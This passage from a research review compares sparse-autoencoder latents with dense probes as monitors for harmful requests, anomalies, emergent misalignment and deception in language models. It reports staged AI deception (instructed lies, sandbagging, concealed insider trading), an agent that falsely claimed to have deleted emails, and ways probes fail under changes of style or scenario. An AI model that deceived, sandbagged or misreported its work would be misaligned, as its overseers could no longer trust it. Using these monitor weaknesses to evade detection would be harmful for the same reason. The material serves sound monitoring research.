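The "living room" latent is clearly imprecise, because it covers only part of the concept in its description. The reconstruction gap suggests that directions are missing or distorted, and in simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a poor dictionary was also usually the bottleneck. A larger dictionary doesn't seem to help. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents performed almost equally well on ordinary test data, and the smaller dictionaries did very slightly better.

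### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is one way a latent can come to cover only part of its concept. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a specific feature subsuming a more general one that it often occurs with. In the paper's example, a latent that should represent words starting with S ends up representing only short words starting with S.

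The penalty that makes an SAE sparse also encourages absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "snake" along (0, 1), so that the word "snake" has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction can reconstruct this exactly when both latents have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But if the "snake" latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the activation by itself with an activity of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ.

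Training therefore favours an SAE in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake". The encoder can do this by giving that latent the weights (1, −1), which produce 1 on other words starting with S but 0 on "snake". The reconstruction is still perfect, and a dense probe with weights (1, 0) still detects that "snake" starts with S.

A harmful-request detector could fail in the same way. Suppose an SAE has a general latent for help with crimes, but a more specific latent for forgery has absorbed part of it. A 1-sparse probe trained on requests about burglary and fraud would use the general latent and look almost perfect. It would miss requests about forgery, because the general latent is inactive on them and the probe doesn't use the specific one.

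Absorption could therefore explain both the excellent scores on familiar data and the poor transfer. Narayanaswamy and colleagues propose that absorption and poor generalization both come from training objectives that allow such shortcuts. This is still a hypothesis, and it may not apply to the "living room" latent, which could have failed in French simply because its SAE was trained mostly on English.

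### The same request in a different context

Changes much smaller than translation can also alter which latents are active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested this with 1,000 English prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models. They changed each prompt in six ways while keeping a target phrase intact, then compared the latents active on the phrase's last token before and after each change.

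Four of the six prompt changes altered the context or format, such as adding an unrelated sentence before the prompt or putting the label "Prompt:" in front of it. The other two were small edits to punctuation or wording. Mei and Ma measured overlap as the number of latents active both before and after a change, divided by the number active in either case. Overlap was 0.69 to 0.78 for the small edits but 0.36 to 0.39 for changes of context or format. After those larger changes, 45% to 50% of the active latents were new.

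The changes were also systematic. Mei and Ma used some versions of each prompt to select latents that shifted strongly and consistently in one direction. On other versions, these latents shifted in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same candidates.

They then trained SAE probes to detect harmful prompts, using Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the prompts reversed 4.2% to 9.5% of the probes' decisions, depending on the model and the type of change. The AUROC stayed above 0.90 throughout, so an evaluation based on AUROC alone would have missed much of this instability.

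A small number of latents accounted for many of the probes' errors on altered prompts. The Gemma probe used 415 latents and the Llama probe used 862, but Mei and Ma corrected about 72% of these errors by resetting about 20 of the selected latents to their values on the original prompt. An operator couldn't fix the probes this way, because the method requires the unaltered version of each prompt.

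Adding altered prompts to the probes' training data barely improved how well they ranked prompts. With a random sample of altered prompts, the lowest AUROC for any type of alteration was 0.926 on Gemma and 0.907 on Llama, compared with 0.926 and 0.906 for the original probes.

Mei and Ma did not run a dense probe on the raw activations, so their results don't show whether SAE probes are more sensitive to context than dense probes. A good SAE should activate some different latents when the context changes, because a language model's activation at a word reflects the text before it. These changes are a problem for a detector only because some of them affect latents it gives weight to.

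### Attempts to repair SAEs

Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to reduce absorption by changing the text used to train SAEs. They gave each token a 0.3 probability of being replaced with "…" before the language model processed the text. This breaks up words that usually occur together, so a general feature is less consistently present alongside a specific latent.

They tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using Matryoshka SAEs, which nest dictionaries of different sizes to reduce absorption. In the sparsest setting, with 20 active latents, masking raised the score for avoiding absorption from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma. On the eight shifted tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, it improved the average AUROC of SAE probes by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. Dense probes still did better on both models.

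The Gemma result is more interesting because masking slightly lowered the SAE's score on a separate benchmark of ordinary probing tasks, from 74.5 to 74.2, so the improvement on shifted data doesn't seem to come from better probes in general. On Pythia, the score on that benchmark rose by about 2 points, so the gain on shifted data may have little to do with robustness. The shifted tests used only the sparsest setting, where masking had the most absorption to remove. With 80 or 160 active latents on Gemma, masking made absorption slightly worse.

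Delisle and Tan (2026) examined a different flaw in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. On certain tokens, many language models produce activations with enormous values in a few entries. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, which SAEs can reconstruct equally well in many ways. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point may therefore produce different latents for that direction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no close match in a second run.

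The same direction can make an SAE look far more accurate than it is. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the SAE loses a signal that a detector needs from this remainder, the usual accuracy measure, total variance explained, barely reflects the loss.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the 50 most important latents then had a match in another run, compared with between 4% and 39.5% before. Reconstruction error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 33.9%.

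These improvements barely affected classification. Delisle and Tan trained probes on 20 latents for four tasks involving sentiment, news topics and emotion, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model. The tasks didn't test distribution shift, so the improvements could still help there. But the flaw probably doesn't explain much of the earlier negative results from Gemma 2, because it only mildly affected the two Gemma 2 models they tested. The 50 most important latents in those models already had a match in another run about 90% of the time.

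Changes to SAE design have also done little to improve probing so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs that appeared between October 2023 and December 2024, the most recent being the Matryoshka SAE. For each design, they chose the SAE whose 16-latent probes had the best average score on ordinary test data. Any improvement from older to newer designs was much smaller than the variation in scores.

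### Whether better SAEs would be enough

Some of the failures are clearly due to current SAEs. Dense probes transferred to French and to new jailbreaks, so the language models did contain the necessary information. Changing only the SAE's training improved its latents, whether by fine-tuning on chat data (Smith and colleagues) or by masking tokens (Narayanaswamy and colleagues). However, neither change was enough for SAE probes to match dense probes, and better reconstruction did not reliably produce better detectors.

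It is harder to say whether a much better SAE would give sparse probes an advantage. Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs are close to finding a model's true concepts, and are unsure that a single correct set exists. They also think it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, so they are reluctant to predict the limits of future SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues raise the possibility that even the model's true features would help a probe generalize only slightly. They suggest testing this on small models trained to play board games, where researchers know what the model has to represent, such as which piece is on each square. A sparse probe could then use the true features without an SAE. If it still did no better than a dense probe on unfamiliar positions, the problem would be the argument for sparse probes rather than the SAEs.

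## Tests where failures are rare or unlabelled

Most of the comparisons so far gave both kinds of detector hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, but developers often have far fewer. If a model conceals a plan once in a million conversations, its developers might have three recorded cases or none. A dense probe needs positive examples to learn from, whereas a suitable latent may already be in the dictionary before anyone has seen a failure. If latents have an advantage, it should therefore appear when labelled failures are scarce.

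### Why scarce labels might favour latents

With one positive and one negative example, a penalised logistic regression sets its weights along the difference between the two activations. That difference reflects the target concept, but also topic, length, tone and everything else that distinguishes the two texts. Averaging out these incidental differences takes many examples. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, except in special cases where the activations are affinely dependent. A perfect fit to a small training set is therefore almost no evidence that the probe has learned the concept.

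A developer who trusts a latent's description, by contrast, only has to choose a threshold, which takes few examples.

The advantage shrinks if the developer has to use the labels to find the latent. Suppose that 1,000 latents in a dictionary are each active on about half of all prompts and are unrelated to the target. With two positive and two negative examples, each latent has a 1 in 16 chance of being active on both positives and neither negative, so about 60 of them will separate the classes perfectly by luck. With eight examples of each class, the chance that even one does so falls to about 1.5%.

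### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, of which 100 are bad, and its detector catches 90% of the bad ones with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags about 10,000 (1% of the other 999,900), so fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless conversations. To measure a rate that low, an evaluator would need about 110,000 harmless conversations to expect even ten false alarms.

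This arithmetic applies equally to latents and dense probes. A latent that responds only to its concept could have the very low false positive rate the operator needs, but so could a good dense probe. Researchers need to compare the two at a strict threshold, on far more harmless cases than most of the studies so far have used, to find out which does better.

### Scarce and unbalanced data in the 113 tasks

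Kantamneni and colleagues expected scarce data to favour SAE probes, and tested this on their 113 classification tasks. They used 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples. Separately, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, keeping it the same in the training and test data.

Adding SAE probes to the other methods gave no meaningful average improvement at any amount of data or any share of positive examples, even though the selection rule picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks in each experiment.

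This is the broadest evidence on scarce labels, and it is evidence against the latents. However, with only two or three examples, the team could not hold any out, so it tuned each probe by how well the probe fitted its own training data. That gave the selection rule little information, and it could easily have missed tasks where an SAE probe was better.

The team also used the scarce labels to choose the latents, so the experiment doesn't test the case most favourable to latents, in which a developer picks one by its description and needs labels only to check it. That case depends on accurate descriptions, and some of the study's descriptions were wrong.

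Failures were also much more common in the unbalanced data than in the example above, making up at least 5% of the data rather than 0.01%. At 5%, a million conversations would include 50,000 bad ones. The detector in the example would then raise 45,000 correct alarms and 9,500 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare failures are. The test sets also averaged only 1,945 examples, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.009%.

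### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A detector can learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it without any labelled failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed an ambitious version of this in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

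A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay in the vault, or whether someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. The predicted images look the same in both cases. ARC's method has four steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Explain, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond in those cases. The model might, for instance, represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next.
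3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. Flag the case if it does not. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation fails.

f(x) is a number that summarises the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted cases.

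A toy example shows how this differs from looking for unusual inputs. Let f = a + b, where a is 1 if the model represents a real diamond in the vault, and b is 1 if it represents a camera rigged to show one. Another internal quantity, c, is 1 if the footage is black and white, and has no effect on f. In the trusted cases, b and c are always 0.

If someone rigs a camera, then a = 0 and b = 1. The output is still 1, but it now comes from b, so a mechanistic detector should flag this case. Black-and-white footage of a real diamond changes only c, which a mechanistic detector should ignore. A detector that measures only how far the internal state is from the trusted states would flag both cases.

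ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would prove impossible. In the meantime, it suggested tests with planted backdoors, which make a model behave differently on certain inputs. A detector that has seen only ordinary inputs should recognise the ones that trigger the backdoor.

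### EleutherAI's tests on models with planted faults

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried cruder versions of the idea on models with planted faults. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name.

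The main detectors were trained only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names not used in training. The test therefore combined a lack of labelled failures with a distribution shift.

The simplest detectors measured how far an activation x was from the trusted activations. One of them used the Mahalanobis distance,

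d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average trusted activation and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. A step in a direction where they rarely vary adds more to the distance than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. Another detector, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

The team also applied distance scores to SAE latents, and tried counting the latents that were active on a test question but never on the trusted ones. The detectors closest to ARC's proposal used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if parts of its activations took other values, such as their averages. Like ARC's proposal, these detectors should not flag an unusual internal state that doesn't affect the answer.

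| Input to the detector | Score | Average AUROC, Llama | Average AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.816 |
| SAE latents | Number of new latents | 0.737 | not reported |
| SAE latents | Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | 0.729 | not reported |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.850 |
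| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.827 |

The latents gave no advantage over raw activations. Across datasets and layers, the scores from counting new latents had a 0.99 correlation with those from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so the two detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The SAEs were trained on the original Llama model and covered only two layers, which may have slightly reduced their performance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the overall results "discouraging" and said the group was giving this work lower priority.

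Attribution did not reliably help either. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. However, attribution did substantially better than the activation-based detectors on Llama's sentiment task. In several other cases, it did modestly better than chance when the activation-based detectors did not, and the reverse was much less common. Attribution therefore seems to pick up some information that distances miss, but simply combining the two did not improve average performance.

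### A dense probe without the right labels

The same study includes a supervised dense probe. The team had no labelled examples of the faulty behaviour, so it trained the probe on automatically generated misconceptions paired with correct statements instead. On Mistral, the probe's average AUROC was 0.642, well below every distance score in the table. It reached 0.743 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but 0.447 on addition, which is worse than guessing. This may be because common misconceptions share something with wrong answers about geography but not with wrong sums.

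The supervised probe clearly failed here because its labels came from a different kind of error. The result doesn't show that interpretable features generalize better, because the detectors that beat the probe on Mistral included plain distances on raw activations, which are no easier to interpret than a dense probe. A fairer test of that claim would also have run the SAE on the misconceptions and checked which latents separated them.

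### What the anomaly detectors responded to

The detectors may have responded to unfamiliar names more than to faulty reasoning. In an earlier version of the datasets, every correct example had the name Alice and every faulty one had the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection on Mistral got worse or did no better on every task except modular addition.

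Even with the extra names, the best Llama detector in the table scored about the same whether the faulty rule gave a wrong answer (0.768) or happened to give the right one (0.763). An ideal mechanistic detector would flag both cases, because the model uses the faulty rule in both. But a detector that responds only to Bob-like names would also flag both, so we can't tell from these scores which of the two this detector is closer to.

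Performance also depended heavily on the task. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the arithmetic tasks but only 0.53 for sentiment, even though the model had clearly learned the faulty behaviour on that task. A developer without labelled failures could not tell which kind of task a new failure resembled.

An AUROC of 0.762 is also far too low for rare failures. If the scores of faulty and non-faulty cases are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with this AUROC catches about 9% of failures at a false positive rate of 1%. In the example of a million conversations, it would raise nine correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

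Faulty cases were not rare in EleutherAI's test data, which helped some of the detectors. Methods that could also use the unlabelled test data did modestly better than the rest. The best of them, which looked for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data, raised the average on Llama to 0.791. If only one case in 10,000 were faulty, the faulty cases would barely change the variation in a batch, and most of this benefit would probably disappear. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need more work before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

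### Unfamiliar inputs

Two studies from 2026 report more success with SAEs on an easier task, flagging inputs that are unlike a model's training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, expected unfamiliar text to activate more latents, including rare ones, and to be harder for an SAE to reconstruct. They combined these signs into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

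Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, s is the median reconstruction error on its training data, zᵢ is the activity of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that latent is active. A latent active on half of the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9 times its activity.

In a controlled test, the team trained a small language model and its SAEs only on simple stories without typos, then added typos to new stories. The energy score separated the stories with typos from those without better than the Mahalanobis distance did, and much better than entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

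*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to images. Its method, SAID, trains SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and stores the average latent activations for each class of familiar images. It compares a new image's latents with the averages for the class that the classifier predicts, and flags the image as unfamiliar if they match poorly. The team compared SAID with seven existing methods on two classifiers.

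| What the detector had to recognise | AUROC, SAE-based score | AUROC, best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in 20% of the words | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Typos in 80% of the words | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Images of unfamiliar things, vision transformer | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| Images of unfamiliar things, ResNet-50 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

On ResNet-50, SAID's advantage disappears at a fixed threshold. When each method flagged 5% of familiar images, SAID missed 30.5% of unfamiliar ones, while the best baseline missed 29.3%. On the vision transformer, SAID missed 26.4% and the best baseline missed 33.9%. Its largest gains there came on images very different from ordinary photographs, such as handwritten digits. On the hardest set of images, it only matched the best baseline.

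Some of the gain may come from the layers SAID uses. Many earlier methods use only a classifier's last layer. Karmacharya and colleagues gave earlier layers to one of the baselines, which compares an image with the familiar images most similar to it, and that baseline improved more than SAID did. They still rate SAID the better method overall.

These are mostly modest successes for SAE-based scores, but the baselines were other unsupervised methods, so the results don't show whether latents generalize better than a supervised probe for a particular kind of failure.

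### Why unfamiliar does not mean harmful

An input can be unfamiliar without being harmful. In the small model trained on stories, the average energy score was 527.9 for ordinary stories, 568.7 for stories with typos in half their words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare. An operator who treated high scores as dangerous would flag Shakespeare before the misspelled stories. Harmful inputs can also be familiar, since a request for help with a burglary may use only common words and ideas.

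Suresh and colleagues also applied their approach to jailbreaks, using 9,938 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B. To learn why some jailbreaks work, they compared successful jailbreaks with unsuccessful ones and did not include harmless prompts. Successful jailbreaks activated more latents on average. A detector based on the number of extra active latents classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly and mislabelled 32% of the unsuccessful jailbreaks as successful.

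That is too weak to serve as a detector by itself, and the experiment doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag. Suppose 2% of the harmless conversations in the million-conversation example contain poetry, heavy misspelling or an uncommon language. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would raise about 20,000 false alarms on those alone, and would miss every bad conversation in ordinary prose.

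An unfamiliarity score could still be useful alongside a probe. An operator can use it to see when an input is unlike the probe's training data, which makes a low probe score less reassuring than usual. For that purpose, the unfamiliarity score has to predict where the probe makes mistakes, and neither study tested whether it does.

### Persona latents as an early warning

OpenAI has used latents to look for a failure in a whole model instead of in a single conversation. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI used SAEs to compare models before and after such fine-tuning. It found several "misaligned persona" latents that become more active in the misaligned models, including one for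 a toxic persona.

The toxic persona latent's activity could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases, it also predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before OpenAI's tests of sampled answers showed any. OpenAI's *Emergent misalignment*, a post on the same research, proposes using interpretability as an early-warning system.

An internal measure can plausibly give earlier warning than sampled answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer 0.5% of the time, a test of 100 answers has a 61% chance of finding no misaligned ones. But a latent's average activity could already be higher than normal in all 100 answers.

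A dense probe could have the same advantage, because it also gives every answer a continuous score. OpenAI's summary of the detection result doesn't mention a comparison with one. The finding therefore supports monitoring a model's internals, but it doesn't show that latents do this better than dense probes.

Finding the persona latents also required examples of the failure, because OpenAI identified them by studying models that were already misaligned. The latents may transfer from known cases of emergent misalignment to new training procedures, which is closer to the original claim than flagging unfamiliar text is. But a latent for a toxic persona might not activate in a model that is misaligned in a less obvious way, such as one that stays polite while hiding its intentions.

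Some evidence suggests that these latents affect the behaviour as well as correlate with it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a latent for the normal assistant persona. Its activity fell more than any other latent's in misaligned models compared with controls, and artificially changing its activity brought the models' misalignment score below 1%. A latent that affects the behaviour seems more likely to generalize than one that merely accompanies it in the training data. However, dense directions can also change a model's behaviour, so this doesn't establish an advantage for latents either.

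A direct comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could fine-tune models on several kinds of bad data, use the models trained on some kinds to choose a latent and train a dense probe, then test both on models trained on the other kinds. They would also need many harmlessly fine-tuned models to measure false alarms. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* extends the search for persona latents to models with public weights, so researchers outside OpenAI could run such a test.

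## Tests on deceptive behaviour

Developers have no labelled examples of successful deception, so researchers stage it, train detectors on one staged version and test them on another. Only a few of these tests include latents. Many more cover only dense probes, and their results show how much room there is for latents to improve on those probes.

### How researchers stage deception

Language models rarely deceive without a reason, so researchers give them one. These are the most common set-ups:

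- Instructed lies: a system prompt, which sets out instructions before the conversation starts, tells the model to be deceptive.
- Role-play: the prompt casts the model as a character with an incentive to lie, and the user asks about the thing the character wants to hide.
- Concealed insider trading: the model acts as a simulated stock trader, uses inside information and hides that it did so.
- Sandbagging: the model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.
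- Games with hidden roles: *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses Among Us, where a few impostors try to eliminate the other players without being found out.

Probes for instructed lies are usually trained on true statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains the method, which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). One system prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, and another asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's answer. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe uses only activations from before the answer turns out to be true or false. The probe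 learns to tell which prompt came before the statement, and the researchers hope that it does so by detecting an intention to deceive.

### When a false statement is a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle, it may simply have the date wrong. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set aside the question of intent and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

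- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states the fact when it has no reason to lie, but contradicts it under pressure.
- The model learned to predict its training text well, which it could only have done by learning the fact.

This definition leaves out some deception. Anthropic points out that a model can hide a lot without saying anything untrue. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes how impostors in Among Us can deceive with words during meetings and with actions between meetings.

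Even with a full record of what a model did, researchers can struggle to tell what it believed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. The model used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The record shows that the report was false, but not whether the model knew this. Zhang and colleagues therefore label the behaviour and make no claim about intent.

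According to Anthropic's summary, a separate 2025 paper from Google DeepMind argues that strategic deception is fundamentally difficult to distinguish from a reflexive response. For example, a model that denies knowing how to make a weapon may be lying or repeating a stock refusal. *Still no lie detector for language models* argues that even if language models have beliefs, two prominent methods for reading those beliefs from activations are unlikely to work, for conceptual reasons.

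*Did you lie?*, a study by Cooney, Africa and Irving from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. This makes earlier results on those models hard to interpret, whether the detectors did well or badly.

Honest and deceptive examples can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with deception. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez et al.) tested classifiers that detect sandbagging from a model's text. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise the model. These classifiers didn't use activations, but a probe trained on badly matched examples could learn a similar shortcut.

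### Latents and dense probes on the same lies

Apollo trained dense probes and SAE probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on scenarios that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that logistic regression on raw activations was best at separating deceptive answers from conversations unrelated to deception. The methods performed about equally well at separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

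The comparison with unrelated conversations probably matters more to an operator, since almost everything a monitor reads is unrelated to deception. On this evidence, the SAE probes had no advantage and raised more false alarms. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Apollo's dense probes, so the SAE probes had little room to do better. Natarajan and colleagues note that the dense probes sometimes flagged completely honest responses, a flaw that an AUROC can hide.

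Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a comparison that left much more room for improvement. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues that contains 72,863 lies and honest answers. Both kinds of probe used the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, and these are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

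| What the model lies about | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question with harmful uses | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Latents gave no overall advantage with other classifiers either. The largest gain came with a simple classifier that scores each activation along the difference between the two classes' averages. On lies about the model itself, its AUROC rose from 0.53 with raw activations to 0.63 with latents, still below the 0.67 for logistic regression. On the two tests with harmful content, where Moustafa and colleagues mention a possible benefit, no AUROC rose by more than 0.01.

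This test has the opposite of the ceiling problem. When neither detector learns anything that transfers, we can't tell from the scores which kind transfers better. Moustafa and colleagues also didn't run significance tests, so the small differences in the table may be noise.

The team also trained new probes on half of each test set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. On the other half, these probes had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.92 with raw activations and almost the same with latents. The latents therefore held nearly as much information about these lies as the raw activations did, and the earlier failures seem to have occurred because the rules learned from DolusChat did not carry over to these lies.

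The comparison may also be flawed because Gemma 2 27B may not have told the lies itself. *Literature Review*, a blog summary of Liars' Bench, lists the four models that supplied the lies, and Gemma 2 27B isn't among them. If Gemma 2 only processed other models' lies, it was not withholding any information. That would matter most for the test about the user's gender, because the models in that test had learned the gender in fine-tuning.

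### Latents described as deception

An operator with no labelled examples might search a dictionary for latents described as deception and monitor those. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game of hidden political roles. They gave each model an invented transcript in which it is secretly the leader of one side and the other players demand to know its allegiance. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

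The team then checked Gemma Scope latents whose descriptions suggested that they should respond to these lies:

| Description of the latent | During the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

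The inactive latents may respond more to text about deception, such as a news story about a fraud, than to acts of deception, such as a player's false claim to be on the other side. Templeton and colleagues raised the same concern, distinguishing knowledge of lies from lying. The latent for secrecy isn't necessarily a good lie detector either, because the game is full of secrets even when the model doesn't lie. To be useful as one, it would have to stay inactive when a model admits its role.

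DeLeeuw and colleagues also raised and lowered more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B. The model continued to lie about its role, although the same method stopped it from mentioning bananas. This is evidence that the deception latents don't control the lying, but they could still be a good sign of it.

The team had more success when it chose latents from data instead of descriptions. It collected answers to 149 insider-trading prompts and looked for the latents that differed most between answers that made the trade and answers that refused. The two groups formed clearly separate clusters in plots of the latents' activity. However, the most useful latents had descriptions such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". They may only distinguish text about carrying out a trade from text that declines to, which would be of little help in detecting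 whether the model hides what it has done.

*Among Us* (2025) reports a better outcome in another game with hidden roles, where both dense probes and SAEs helped detect deception out of distribution. The results from the two games suggest that latents can carry a usable signal about lying, but that searching their descriptions for the word "deception" is a poor way to find it.

### Changes of style and scenario

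Dense probes for deception can fail after a shift in style that barely changes the meaning. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained them on Gemma 3 models of four sizes, using factual questions and system prompts that asked the model to answer truthfully or falsely. On new examples of the same kind, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then tested the probes on eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and sarcasm. On the largest model (27 billion parameters), the change of style reduced the probes to chance.

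Kumar fixed most of this by adding four of the styles to the training data. On the four held-out styles, the new probes' average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The original failure was therefore mostly due to narrow training data. Any test of whether latents cope better with style should include a dense probe trained on a few extra styles, since these are easy to add.

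Changing the scenario caused failures that were harder to explain away. Kumar trained and tested probes on three kinds of deception: instructed lies, role-play, and answers on the MASK benchmark that contradict what the model seems to believe.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | MASK | 0.215 | 0.147 |
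| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.854 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Instructed lies | 0.327 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.488 | 0.502 |

Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own kind of deception. On the two largest models, Kumar checked whether the probes were failing because their layer suited only their training data. Switching to the best layer for the test data did not help on average.

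Kumar concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction in the activations, partly because a probe restricted to the direction in which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe on the top five such directions reached at least 0.908. This is weak evidence because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers. The full logistic regression also uses just one direction, and it was almost perfect. The transfer results are better evidence that different kinds of deception don't share a direction. If they don't, no single latent will detect them all either.

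Bajwa and Poesio found a similar contrast using Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five probes on true statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. On AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. On a role-play set of 742 examples, the best probe reached only 0.706.

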